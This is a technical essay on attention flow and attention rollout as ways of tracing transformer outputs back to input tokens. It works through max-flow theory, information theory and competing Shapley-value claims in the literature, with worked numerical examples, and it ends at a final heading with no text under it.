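# Why information is not conserved in transformer residual streams, and what flow values can still show

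## What do a residual stream, a network flow and a bit of information each measure?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and, in each layer, lets each position in the sequence collect material from other positions. Most large language models are transformers. People who study them often talk about information "flowing" from one word to another. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) takes the word literally, treating a transformer's internal weights as the capacities of pipes and computing how much could run through them. In a network of pipes, whatever runs into a junction must run out of it. Whether a transformer obeys that rule depends on whether we are tracking the vectors that the network adds together, an amount of flow as defined in flow theory, or information measured in bits. These three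 quantities follow different arithmetic rules.

### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (512 in the base model), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. Each position then has one running vector, which at any depth is the sum of these two vectors and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding its result. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) represents the whole network as a row of such streams, one per token, connected by the layers' blocks.

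Only attention heads connect one position's stream to another's. Each head computes three shorter vectors from every stream, called the query, key and value. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position it can attend to. It divides these scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key, which keeps long vectors from producing huge scores. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives every position a positive attention weight and makes the weights sum to 1. The head multiplies each position's value vector by its weight, sums the results, and adds the sum to the stream being updated. In models that generate text, a mask removes later positions, so a word cannot draw on words that come after it.

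In an invented example, a head's reader is the third token of a text, and the scaled scores for positions one, two and three are 2, 1 and 0 (a reader may attend to itself). Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their weighted sum is (0.755, 0.335). The head adds this result to the third token's stream. If we ignore the last matrix, which brings the result up to the stream's full length, two coordinates that held (3, −1) now hold (3.755, −0.665).

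Positions one and two have lost nothing, because the head computed value vectors from their streams without changing the streams. Their streams do change in the same layer, but only because attention also adds an output to each of them. Elhage and colleagues describe the basic action of heads as "moving information" between tokens, which is convenient but slightly inaccurate, since the original stays where it was.

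In *Patterns and Messages*, a plain-language series on the transformer's inner workings, McCormick uses "message" for what a position offers to later positions. McCormick notes that when a model produces text one token at a time, messages stay fixed once written. A text of 8,192 tokens leaves about eight million messages in Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model. Later positions all draw on the same messages and differ mainly in the weights they put on them.

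Each position's attention weights sum to 1 over the positions it reads from, but no similar rule limits the total attention a position receives from all its readers. The weights also sum to 1 separately in each head. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in every attention layer, each with value vectors of length 64. Elhage and colleagues show that the layer's output is the same as if each head ran alone and added its result to the stream.

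The other half of a layer is the feed-forward network, which later papers usually call the MLP. It expands a position's vector (from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the original transformer), sets the negative numbers to zero, shrinks the result back to the stream's length, and adds it to the stream. It processes each position separately with the same weights, so it can change what a stream holds but cannot bring in information from other positions.

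Transformers also rescale vectors to control their size, a step known as layer normalisation, so the stream is not always a pure sum. Vaswani and colleagues rescaled the stream itself after every addition. Many later models rescale only the copy that a layer reads, so their stream is a running sum, at least up to the final output.

### Pipes, junctions and cuts

Flow theory grew out of T. E. Harris's question about how much freight a rail network can carry in a steady state from one city to another when each link has a fixed capacity. Harris put the question to Ford and Fulkerson, who took it up in 1956 in *Maximal Flow Through a Network*. Schrijver examined the long-secret report that Harris and F. S. Ross wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1955, and found that they had applied their method to the Soviet rail network.

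A flow network is a set of nodes joined by directed edges, each with a capacity, the most it can carry. One node is the source and another is the sink. A flow assigns an amount to every edge under two conditions. No edge may carry more than its capacity, and at every node other than the source and the sink, the amount coming in must equal the amount going out. The second condition is called flow conservation. Ford and Fulkerson did not need to state it separately because they defined a flow as a collection of complete journeys from source to sink, each with a number attached, so whatever enters an intermediate node also leaves it. They acknowledged that this definition excludes some things one might call a flow, such as trains that run up a dead end and back, but judged that this does no harm for transport.

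The maximum flow is the largest total that can get from source to sink under these conditions. For example, a reservoir R supplies a town T through two junctions, A and B. The pipe capacities, in litres per second, are 4 from R to A, 2 from R to B, 1 from A to B, 2 from A to T, and 4 from B to T.

Two litres can flow along R–A–T, which fills the pipe from A to T. Another 2 can flow along R–B–T, which fills the pipe from R to B. One more litre can flow along R–A–B–T, filling the pipe from A to B and bringing the total to 5. Flow is conserved at both A and B. 3 litres enter A and 3 leave (2 to T, 1 to B), while B takes in 3 and passes on 3.

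Is 5 the best possible? The pipe from R to A still has room for another litre, and so does the pipe from B to T. But a further litre at A would have nowhere to go, since both exits are full, and conservation forbids it to pile up there. Cuts turn this observation into a proof. A cut is a set of pipes whose removal separates the reservoir from the town, and all the water has to cross it somewhere, so the combined capacity of any cut limits the flow. With two junctions there are four ways to draw the line:

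| Nodes on the reservoir's side | Pipes that cross to the town's side | Combined capacity |
|---|---|---|
| R | R→A, R→B | 6 |
| R, A | R→B, A→B, A→T | 5 |
| R, B | R→A, B→T | 8 |
| R, A, B | A→T, B→T | 6 |

The smallest cut has capacity 5, so no arrangement can deliver more than 5, and the one above delivers exactly that. The reservoir's outlets can carry 6 in total, and so can the town's inlets, so neither set is the bottleneck. Ford and Fulkerson proved that the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut in every such network, a result called the max-flow min-cut theorem. They call a cut's capacity an "obvious upper bound" on the flow. The harder part of the proof is showing that some flow always reaches the smallest cut's capacity.

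The theorem shows that the pipes can carry five litres per second to the town, but the amount that arrives on a given day depends on the taps.

It also assumes that any litre of water can substitute for any other, as in a network with a single source. Ford and Fulkerson point out that the theorem fails when there are several sources and each must ship to its own destination. In their example, the smallest cut that separates every source from its destination has a capacity of 4, but at most 3 units can be shipped.

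### Counting in bits

Elias, Feinstein and Shannon (1956) proved the same theorem for networks whose branches have limited capacity, in the year Ford and Fulkerson published their paper. Claude Shannon had founded information theory eight years earlier, and information as he defined it is not conserved the way freight is.

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set the meaning of messages aside. What matters to an engineer, he argued, is that the actual message is one out of a set of possible ones, and that the system has to cope with whichever turns up. Information is then a matter of how much uncertainty a message removes. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

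H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because one can mostly guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none.

Entropy therefore describes a range of possibilities, never a single case. When a transformer runs once on a fixed prompt, every number inside it has a definite value, so there are attention weights to examine but no uncertainty to measure in bits. Measuring information requires a whole distribution of prompts. One can then calculate how much the numbers at some position narrow down which prompt was used. The amount of information also doesn't depend on the size of the numbers. Doubling every entry of a vector doubles its length but leaves its information unchanged, because halving the entries recovers the original vector.

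Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose Ada flips a fair coin and Ben, watching through fog, writes down the result. He is right 90% of the time, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Before reading Ben's note, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. Afterwards 0.47 bits remain, so the note carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. Shannon showed that knowing one variable never raises the average uncertainty about another, so mutual information is never negative. It is zero only when the two variables are independent.

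Suppose Carla copies Ben's note in bad light, and she also copies it correctly nine times in ten. Her copy matches the coin when she and Ben are both right or both wrong, which happens with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. That leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty, so her copy carries only 0.32 bits about the coin. A more careful copy could carry more, but never more than the 0.53 bits in Ben's note. This is an example of the data processing inequality, which states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z has no more information about X than Y has. It holds because anyone who has Y can do the processing themselves, including any random steps, and so has everything that Z could reveal. Shannon's paper includes a related theorem that the output of a finite encoding device never has more entropy than its input, and has the same entropy if a second device can undo the encoding.

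The inequality depends on the condition "only by way of Y". If Carla had also glimpsed the coin, she might have known more than Ben without violating the inequality.

Conservation is an equality, so it rules out losses as well as gains. A junction that takes in 3 litres has to pass on 3. The data processing inequality only sets an upper limit, so it allows losses. If Ben burns his note, 0.53 bits about the coin are lost from that route and don't turn up anywhere else. The limit also applies to each recipient separately. If Ada tells both Ben and Carla the true result, each of them has 1 bit about the coin, and telling Carla doesn't reduce what Ben has. Together they still have only 1 bit, because neither can tell the other anything new, so their shares can't be added like litres.

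Of the 3 litres that reach junction A each second, the litre that turns off towards B can't also go down the pipe that leads straight to the town. But a clerk at the junction who knew the result of the coin toss could send it down both pipes and still know it.

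## How does attention flow turn attention weights into a conserved quantity?

Attention weights don't obey flow conservation on their own, because a position keeps its content no matter how many positions attend to it. Abnar and Zuidema obtained a conserved quantity by treating each weight as a capacity and using a maximum-flow algorithm to assign flows that balance at every node.

Attention flow is meant to trace an output back to the words of the input. An attention weight links two streams, and after a few layers every stream holds material from many tokens, so a weight on the stream above "key" is no longer a weight on the word "key". The main test case was a small transformer with six layers of eight heads, trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", the model should go by "key" and ignore "cabinets". The prediction comes from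 the final stream of an extra token added for this purpose. In the plotted sentences, this token spread its attention almost evenly over all positions above the third layer, so those weights don't show which word the model relied on.

### Building the network

Each layer of the model has eight heads, each with its own set of attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema average each layer's eight sets into one matrix W, with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it attends to. Each row of W still sums to 1.

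Averaging across heads can hide a specialised head. If one head in eight puts all its weight on a word and the other seven put none there, the word's average weight is 0.125. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, describe what may be an example. They tested RoBERTa, a language model, in a version tuned to classify sentiment. It gave the sentence "John is a good killer" an 89% probability of being negative, but with a smiling emoji added at the end, it gave a 59% probability of being positive. The averaged flows still ranked "killer" highest among the ordinary tokens and were low for the emoji, although some individual heads had a flow of 1.0 to the emoji. Abnar and Zuidema suggest studying a single head by using its own weights in its layer and the combined weights of all heads in the layers below, because the feed-forward networks mix the heads'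 outputs.

The next step accounts for the residual connection, the addition of a layer's output to the stream. If V holds the streams at all positions, Abnar and Zuidema write the update as V + WV, or (W + I)V, where the identity matrix I gives every position a weight of 1 on itself. This leaves out the value matrices and the feed-forward network. The rows of W + I sum to 2, so they halve the matrix:

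A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

Each position now gets at least half its input from its own stream in the layer below. The one-half comes from the rescaling, not from a measurement of how much a stream actually keeps.

The matrices then become a graph with one column of nodes for the input tokens and another after each layer. Each column has a node for every position. An edge runs from each position j in one column to each position i in the next, and its capacity is the entry of A in row i and column j. With six positions and six layers, the graph has 42 nodes and 216 edges.

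Finally, one computes the maximum flow between an output position and an input token. This is the attention flow for that pair, and it is computed separately for each token. Abnar and Zuidema send the flow from the output down to the token, while Metzger and colleagues send it from the token up to the output. The maximum is the same either way, as Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) point out in *Generalized Attention Flow*, because reversing all the edges turns any flow into another of equal size. In the upward direction, which is also the order in which the transformer computes, a reader's weights lie on its incoming edges.

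Attention flow is conserved because the definition of a flow requires it. Abnar and Zuidema took the capacity limit and the conservation rule from a standard algorithms textbook and applied both to the attention graph. They did not argue separately that a transformer conserves anything.

### Products and minimums

The same paper introduced attention rollout, which uses the same graph but treats each weight as a proportion. If one position gets 0.25 of its content from a second position, and the second got 0.75 of its content from some token, then 0.25 × 0.75 of the first position's content comes from that token by that path. A token's rollout score is the sum of such products over all paths to the output. Multiplying the layers' matrices computes all these sums at once. Each matrix's rows sum to 1, so the scores for any one output also sum to 1.

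In attention flow, the value of a single path is its smallest weight, just as a line of pipes carries only what its narrowest pipe allows. The difference between this minimum and the product of the path's weights grows with depth. For a path with a weight of 0.5 in each of six layers, the minimum is 0.5 and the product is about 0.016.

Two tokens and two layers are enough to see both methods at work. Suppose that attention is uniform, so every entry of W is 0.5. Then A has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) in both layers. Four paths lead to output 1, two from each token, and each passes through one of the two nodes in the middle column:

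| Path to output 1 | Weights along it | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1, middle 1 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.75 |
| Token 1, middle 2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Token 2, middle 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Token 2, middle 2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

Adding the products gives rollout scores of 0.625 for token 1 and 0.375 for token 2. In a network this small, the two paths from a token share no edge, so the maximum flow is the sum of their minimums, which is 1.0 for token 1 and 0.5 for token 2. Removing the edges from token 2 to middle 1 and from middle 2 to output 1 separates token 2 from the output. This cut has a total capacity of 0.5, which confirms that the flow from token 2 cannot be larger.

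The flows sum to 1.5, but the edges into output 1 have a combined capacity of 1. This is possible because each token's flow was calculated separately, with the full capacity of the network available. Running both flows at once would put 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 on the edge from middle 1 to output 1, which has a capacity of 0.75, and 0.5 on the edge from middle 2, which has a capacity of 0.25. So the separate values can't serve as shares of one total. A joint flow from all tokens would stay within the total of 1, but we would then need a way to divide it among them. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) uses the Shapley value for this.

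In deeper networks, the minimums no longer add up to the maximum flow, because paths overlap. With a third layer of the same weights, four paths lead from token 2 to output 1, each with a minimum of 0.25. But the path that goes to position 1, back to position 2 and then to position 1 again shares its first edge with one of the other paths and its last edge with another, so the maximum flow is 0.75, not 1.0. Abnar and Zuidema use a maximum-flow algorithm to handle such overlaps, which makes the method slower. They estimate that the running time of rollout grows with the square of the number of tokens and that of attention flow with the fourth power, so doubling the length of a text multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 16.

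With a fourth layer, token 2 has four places to cross over, and its flow reaches 1.0, the same as token 1's. Rollout still distinguishes the two tokens, giving 0.53 and 0.47. Abnar and Zuidema saw a milder version of this in their trained models, where flow scores were spread over a set of strongly attended tokens without sharp distinctions among them, and rollout scores were more focused.

### Why rollout never exceeds flow

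For both tokens in the example, the rollout score is smaller than the flow. In any attention graph, the rollout score is never larger than the flow. The proof is short if we define a flow as Ford and Fulkerson did, as a collection of paths from source to sink with an amount assigned to each.

Suppose each path from a token t to an output o carries an amount equal to the product of the weights on that path. The total that arrives at o is, by definition, the rollout score. Flow is conserved because each amount travels the whole path. We still need to check that no edge carries more than its capacity.

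Consider an edge with capacity a that runs from position j to reader i in the next column. Any path that uses it consists of a stretch from t to j, the edge itself, and a stretch from i to o. Adding up the products over all such paths gives

load on the edge = (rollout score from t to j) × a × (rollout score from i to o).

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, because the scores at any node are never negative and sum to 1 over the column they start from. The load is therefore at most a, so the rollout amounts form a permissible flow, and the maximum flow is at least as large.

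For token 2 in the example, this construction sends 0.1875 along each of two paths, while the maximum flow sends the full 0.25 that the edges allow on each. In the first layer, there is only one edge from a token to an output, so the product and minimum of the weights along that path are equal and the two methods agree.

In *Flow-Attentional Graph Neural Networks*, Plettenberg, Köhler and colleagues (2025) study neural networks for power grids and electronic circuits, where current splits at junctions. They prove a lemma that if the weights on each node's outgoing edges sum to 1, and the node passes on whatever enters it in those proportions, the resulting amounts are a conserved flow. Attention weights satisfy this condition if we run the graph from the output to the tokens, because the edges leaving a reader are then the ones whose weights sum to 1. Rollout amounts to releasing one unit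 at the output and letting it split at every node on the way to the tokens.

### Where conservation binds

In the upward direction, each reader's incoming capacities sum to 1, so no node can receive more than one unit and no attention flow into a single output can exceed 1. A node's outgoing capacities have no fixed total. Suppose all ten positions in a layer put their whole attention on position 1. After the residual step, position 1 has a weight of 1 on itself and the nine other readers each have a weight of 0.5 on it, so its outgoing edges have a total capacity of 5.5. If that node lies between two layers, conservation limits its outflow to its inflow, which is at most 1. At least 4.5 of the outgoing capacity therefore stays unused, whichever flow the algorithm picks.

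The rule applies only at nodes between the chosen token and the output. A single-layer network has no such nodes, so attention flow returns the entries of A. From the second layer on, the most that can flow through a node is often well below 1, because each calculation has only the chosen token as its source. In the two-token example, the edge from middle 1 to output 1 has a capacity of 0.75, but only 0.25 can flow from token 2 into middle 1, so only 0.25 flows out.

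The effect is larger when many nodes read from the same node. Suppose a token can reach an output only through one middle node, and the edge from the token to that node has capacity 0.1. Ten later nodes read from the middle node, and each can carry 0.05 on to the output. Conservation limits their total to 0.1. Without it, each could carry its full 0.05, and the output would receive 0.5.

The softmax does not enforce such sharing. Plettenberg and colleagues observe that in standard attention on graphs, a message doesn't depend on how many nodes receive it, so the network can duplicate it freely. They class computation graphs as "informational graphs", in which duplication is normal. To build a network that respects conservation in a power grid, they had to change the softmax so that the weights sum to 1 over each sender's outgoing edges, which means that a sender with more receivers gives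 each of them less.

### Models that generate text

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods only on encoders, transformers in which every position can attend to every other. Text generators are usually decoders, which mask later positions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a decoder both methods will favour the first tokens of a text, and they recommend first normalising for how many positions each position can attend to.

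A small case with three tokens, two layers, uniform attention and no residual step shows how strong this tendency is. Position 1 can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1. Position 2 gives a weight of 1/2 to each of two positions, and position 3 gives 1/3 to each of three. Token 1 can reach output 3 through all three middle nodes, token 2 through two of them, and token 3 only through its own. Each route can carry 1/3, because its second edge has a capacity of 1/3 and its first edge has at least that much. The flows from tokens 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 1, 2/3 and 1/3, although each position attends equally to every position available to it. Rollout is even more uneven here, with scores of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

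Metzger and colleagues extended attention flow to decoders and proposed a correction. Their graph has edges only from a position to itself and to later positions. To explain the prediction of token n, they compute the flow into the last stream at position n − 1, from which the model makes that prediction. They require the correction to satisfy "positional independence", meaning that if every edge had the same capacity c, the corrected flow from every token should be c.

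Dividing token m's flow by n − m would achieve this. Token m can reach the output through positions m to n − 1, which makes n − m routes, so its flow is c(n − m) when capacities are equal and there are at least two layers. The correction also works for the uniform attention above, where dividing by 3, 2 and 1 gives every token 1/3.

The formula in Metzger and colleagues' paper instead divides by 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is the number of output tokens. The two m's cancel, leaving 1 + O − n, which is the same for every token. Dividing all the scores for one prediction by the same number can't remove a difference between tokens, so the formula as printed does not make the scores independent of position. It may be a misprint, since the stated aim is clear.

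The error could affect one of their findings. In GPT-2, a text generator, and in a dialogue model trained on Reddit conversations, they found the first token contributed most to the flow whatever the input. They note that GPT-2 generally attends most to the first token, so the pattern is probably partly real. But if their software follows the printed formula, some of the first token's larger contribution comes from the shape of the graph.

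Metzger and colleagues also cover models with both an encoder and a decoder, which are often used for translation. The encoder's last column of nodes feeds every layer of the decoder, and the decoder's attention weights on encoder positions serve as capacities. A decoder node then has two sets of incoming weights, each summing to 1, so it can take in up to 2 units, and flow values can exceed 1 unless they are rescaled. They caution that flow values have no absolute meaning and can be compared only between tokens in the same layer of the same model, not across architectures.

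### What Abnar and Zuidema claimed

In their 2020 paper, Abnar and Zuidema present both methods as approximations. They describe attention flow as the "maximum possibility" for token identities to reach the higher layers, and rollout as what reaches them if the attention weights are exact proportions. They advise caution in interpreting either set of scores, because using attention weights to approximate information flow requires many simplifying assumptions. They propose using the methods as a diagnostic tool for visualising and debugging a model.

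They regard the looseness of attention flow as an advantage. Rollout follows the weights more strictly, but this adds no accuracy when the weights are only a rough guide. In most of their comparisons, flow matched the effect of blanking out input words at least as well as rollout did. In an explainer on the two methods, Abnar (2020) gives the example "Mary convinced John of … love", in which BERT, a widely used encoder, had to fill in the pronoun. BERT preferred "her". Raw attention and rollout pointed to John, while attention flow pointed to Mary. This is only one example, and we can count flow as correct only by relying on the intuition that a model which answers "her" must have relied on "Mary".

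Abnar also writes that it is wrong to equate attention with explanation, though attention can still support plausible interpretations. Conservation is a property of the flow network that Abnar and Zuidema chose as an approximation, and neither the paper nor the explainer claims that a transformer conserves information. Showing that transformers copy information therefore does not refute them unless one also shows that the approximation misrepresents which tokens an output depends on.

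## Can a maximum flow be divided fairly among input tokens?

In the two-token example, the separate attention flows are 1.0 and 0.5, but output 1 can receive only 1 unit. We need a rule to divide that unit between the tokens. Three papers published between 2021 and 2025 each proposed scores that they claimed were Shapley values, a standard method of fair division from game theory. The two later papers also dispute the 2021 paper's argument.

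The Shapley value applies whenever players earn a joint payoff. A payoff function v gives the amount v(S) that each coalition S of players would earn without the others. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the rise in the payoff when it joins. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give an example of why one might want a fair division. Suppose two parts of a model do the same job, and either alone is enough for a correct prediction. If a correct prediction is worth 1, the part added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. Averaging over both orders gives each part a Shapley value of 0.5. The simpler test of removing one part at a time gives both a score of 0, because the remaining part is still enough.

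The Shapley value is the only rule that has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the whole payoff (efficiency). Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything gets zero. If two games are added together, so are the shares. The drawback is the amount of computation, because n players can form 2ⁿ coalitions, over a billion for a text of 30 tokens.

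### Blocking one node at a time

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that attention flow doesn't require this much computation. In their game, the players are the nodes in a single layer, such as the input tokens, and a coalition's payoff is the total flow through the network when the layer's other nodes are blocked. They run a maximum-flow algorithm once on the whole graph and take the flow out of each node as its Shapley value.

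Their proof relies on nodes in the same layer having no edges between them. They argue that blocking one node removes its outflow from the total and leaves the other nodes' outflows unchanged. A node therefore adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, so its average contribution is that amount. The argument doesn't extend to nodes in different layers, because blocking an early node reduces the flow to later ones.

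They conclude from this result that if a token has some flow in layer k − 1 but none in layer k, the model had extracted everything the token held about the label (the sentiment of a sentence, say) before layer k. Their argument relies on the rule that a player who adds nothing gets zero. But the payoff here is flow, so the rule only supports conclusions about flow. A conclusion about the label would need a payoff measured on the model's predictions.

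Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their result holds only for total flow, which they take to reflect the model's confidence but not its correctness. For a single output position, total flow can't reflect confidence either. The rollout amounts from all tokens together form a permissible flow that always reaches the output's limit of 1, so the total is the same for confident and uncertain predictions.

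### Competition for capacity downstream

Metzger and colleagues rejected the central step of the proof because nodes with no edges between them can still compete for the same capacity later in the network. In their counterexample, a node reads two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, and the next layer reads that node with a weight of only 0.5.

Either token alone can deliver 0.5, but the two together can deliver no more than that, because all their flow must leave through the same edge. The token that joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds 0. Each token's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 0.25.

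A single run of a maximum-flow algorithm might not find this division. It could use all of the exit's capacity for flow from the first token and return 0.5 and 0, which is a valid maximum flow but gives two identical tokens different values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky did not fully formalise their network, so Metzger and colleagues say only that the 2021 method "may" violate symmetry in this way.

One possible defence of the 2021 proof is that it specifies calculating the flow only once, so blocking the first token doesn't change the second token's recorded outflow. But that recorded outflow may be 0 even though the second token could deliver 0.5 alone. A coalition's payoff is then the sum of its members' recorded outflows rather than the amount the coalition can deliver.

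### A separate flow for each token

Metzger and colleagues avoid the competition by calculating a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did. They then define a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' separate flows, which makes each token's flow its Shapley value.

The one-line proof is that if v(S) is the sum of a fixed number xᵢ for each player i in S, then player i always adds xᵢ, so its average contribution is xᵢ. This holds for any fixed numbers, such as the number of letters in each word. Metzger and colleagues call the result trivial and base their case for the method on experiments.

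Efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the payoff, means little here because the payoff is defined as the sum of the scores. In the counterexample, each token scores 0.5, so the payoff of both together is 1.0, twice what their shared exit can carry.

When maximum flow is calculated separately for each token, the same capacity counts in full for every token that could use it. In models that generate text, this favours early tokens. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) also calculated attention flow this way in *RIFT*. They point out that a token's flow can reach the answer position only through last-layer edges from that token's own position or later ones, so the total capacity of those edges limits its flow. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the flow equals this limit.

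Suppose the answer position is the third of three, and its last-layer capacities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for positions one, two and three. If every token reaches its limit, the separate flows are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6. An earlier token then never scores below a later one, whatever the words are. Jin and colleagues found that attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from first to last in 383 of 384 prompts across the Qwen3 models they tested.

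Dividing the joint flow fairly would not remove this ordering. When every token reaches its limit, a coalition can deliver as much as its earliest member can alone. All three tokens can use the last edge, so the Shapley value gives each of them a third of its 0.6. Tokens 1 and 2 share the 0.3 equally, and token 1 gets all of the 0.1 because only it can use it. The resulting values of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 add up to 1 and keep the same order.

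### Many maximum flows with the same total

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht raised a different objection to the 2021 paper. The size of a maximum flow is unique, but several arrangements of flow can often deliver the same total. If a token's score is its outflow in a joint maximum flow, the score depends on which arrangement the algorithm finds.

In the two-token example, the maximum flow doesn't determine how much each token contributes. Output 1 reads middle node 1 with a capacity of 0.75 and middle node 2 with a capacity of 0.25. A joint maximum flow fills both edges, for a total of 1. Token 1 can supply all of it, sending 0.75 through middle node 1 and 0.25 through middle node 2. Token 2 can supply at most 0.25 through each middle node, in which case token 1 supplies the remaining 0.5. Token 1's outflow can therefore be anything from 0.5 to 1, and token 2 supplies the rest.

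This game has unique Shapley values, 0.75 for token 1 and 0.25 for token 2. Token 1 alone can deliver 1.0, token 2 alone 0.5, and the two together 1.0. Token 1 therefore adds 1.0 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second, while token 2 adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second. Each token's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions.

This fair division is a maximum flow, halfway between the two extremes. In larger networks, the fair division is also a maximum flow. When a new token joins, we can extend the existing flow to its new maximum by rerouting it inside the network, without reducing what the earlier tokens send. Each order of joining therefore produces a maximum flow in which every token's outflow equals its credit for that order, and the average of these flows is also a maximum flow. However, a standard algorithm may not return that average.

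Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested this by building each network twice, with all the edges reversed in the second version. The total flows agreed, but the flows on individual edges did not match for any combination of text length and depth they tried. Different edge flows can still give the same token scores. In the three-token, four-layer network they plot, the two solutions differ inside the network but assign the input tokens the same totals of 0.85, 0.93 and 0.93. They report that the token scores also changed for real sentences, including "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart."

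None of this affects the separate flows of Abnar and Zuidema or of Metzger and colleagues, because they score a token by the size of a maximum flow, which is the same for every arrangement.

### Choosing one flow with a log barrier

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht make the joint flow unique by adding a penalty called a log barrier. Their method minimises

−(total flow) − μ × Σ [log f + log(u − f)],

where the sum runs over all edges, f is the flow on an edge, u is the edge's capacity and μ is a small positive number. The logarithm of a number close to zero is hugely negative, so the penalty rises without limit as an edge gets close to empty or full. The solution therefore keeps some distance from every limit. A smaller μ brings the total closer to the true maximum.

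Because of the logarithm's shape, the penalty leaves only one best flow. If two different flows were tied for best, their average would have at least as much total flow and a lower penalty, so neither could have been the best. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report that this solution gives the same token scores when they reverse the edges.

We can work out which division the barrier selects in the two-token example. Let a be the flow from token 1 to middle 1, so that token 2 supplies the remaining 0.75 − a. As μ shrinks towards zero, the method picks the value of a that maximises

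log a + 2 log(0.75 − a) + log(a − 0.5).

The solution is a = 0.592. The same calculation for middle 2 gives 0.092 from token 1 and 0.158 from token 2. Token 1's total is therefore 0.683 and token 2's is 0.317. These totals differ from the Shapley values of the maximum-flow game.

The two rules differ at middle 2. Its exit has a capacity of 0.25, and either token alone could fill it, so the Shapley value would give each token half. The barrier gives more to token 2 because its flow of 0.158 is far below the 0.75 capacity of its edge to middle 2, while token 1's edge has a capacity of only 0.25. If middle 2 were the only route to the output, the two tokens would add the same amount to every coalition, but the barrier would still give them different scores.

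The calculation so far includes only the attention edges. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a node that connects to all the tokens, and their penalty also covers these connecting edges. They set the capacity of each one to the number of tokens, here 2. Including these edges changes the division to 0.667 and 0.333, even though they never limit the flow and don't correspond to anything in the transformer.

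A second extra node joins all the output positions, so the method divides the total flow to all of them. A classifier such as BERT normally uses the output at only one position. When the capacities are plain attention weights, the total therefore includes flow to final streams that the classifier doesn't use.

Other penalties also give a single answer. For one of their comparison scores, Jin and colleagues treat attention weights as electrical conductances and find the flow with the least energy, where an edge carrying flow f contributes f² divided by its conductance. They apply this method to one token at a time, but we can also use it to choose among the joint maximum flows in the example. Each middle node then receives flow in proportion to its attention weights, and the division matches rollout.

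| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate maximum flows | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Any joint maximum flow | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the maximum-flow game | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Log barrier, attention edges only | 0.683 | 0.317 | 1 |
| Log barrier, with connecting edges | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Least energy | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1 |

### A payoff defined as a sum

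Azarkhalili and Libbrecht nevertheless state a theorem that their scores are Shapley values. They define a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' outflows in the one solution that the barrier selects. This makes the game additive by definition, so the one-line proof for the separate flows applies here too. The theorem is correct, but it would also hold for any other row of the table if we fixed that row's numbers instead.

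Their proof repeats the step from 2021. They write that blocking one token doesn't affect the outflow of the others because the method computes the flow only once. They don't cite Metzger and colleagues, whose counterexample shows that this fails when we recalculate the flow for each coalition. The step holds if the payoff only adds up recorded outflows, but such a payoff doesn't measure what a smaller coalition could deliver.

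That proof doesn't rely on uniqueness either. Shapley values are unique only for a given payoff function. If the payoff is defined separately for each maximum flow, as the sum of that flow's outflows, then each flow gives the Shapley values of its own game. Scores can then vary between maximum flows and still be Shapley values, although Azarkhalili and Libbrecht argue that uniqueness rules this out. Their objection does show that the 2021 payoff isn't well defined until someone chooses a flow.

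Raw attention weights are also Shapley values if we define a coalition's payoff as the total attention its members receive. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky offered a proof that attention weights can't be Shapley values except in degenerate cases, but it doesn't cover this payoff. It assumes that when a token leaves, the attention it received goes to the remaining tokens, whereas here the weights stay fixed. If we are free to choose a payoff that fits the scores, we can't tell good scores from bad ones by checking whether they are Shapley values.

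### What a unique answer is worth

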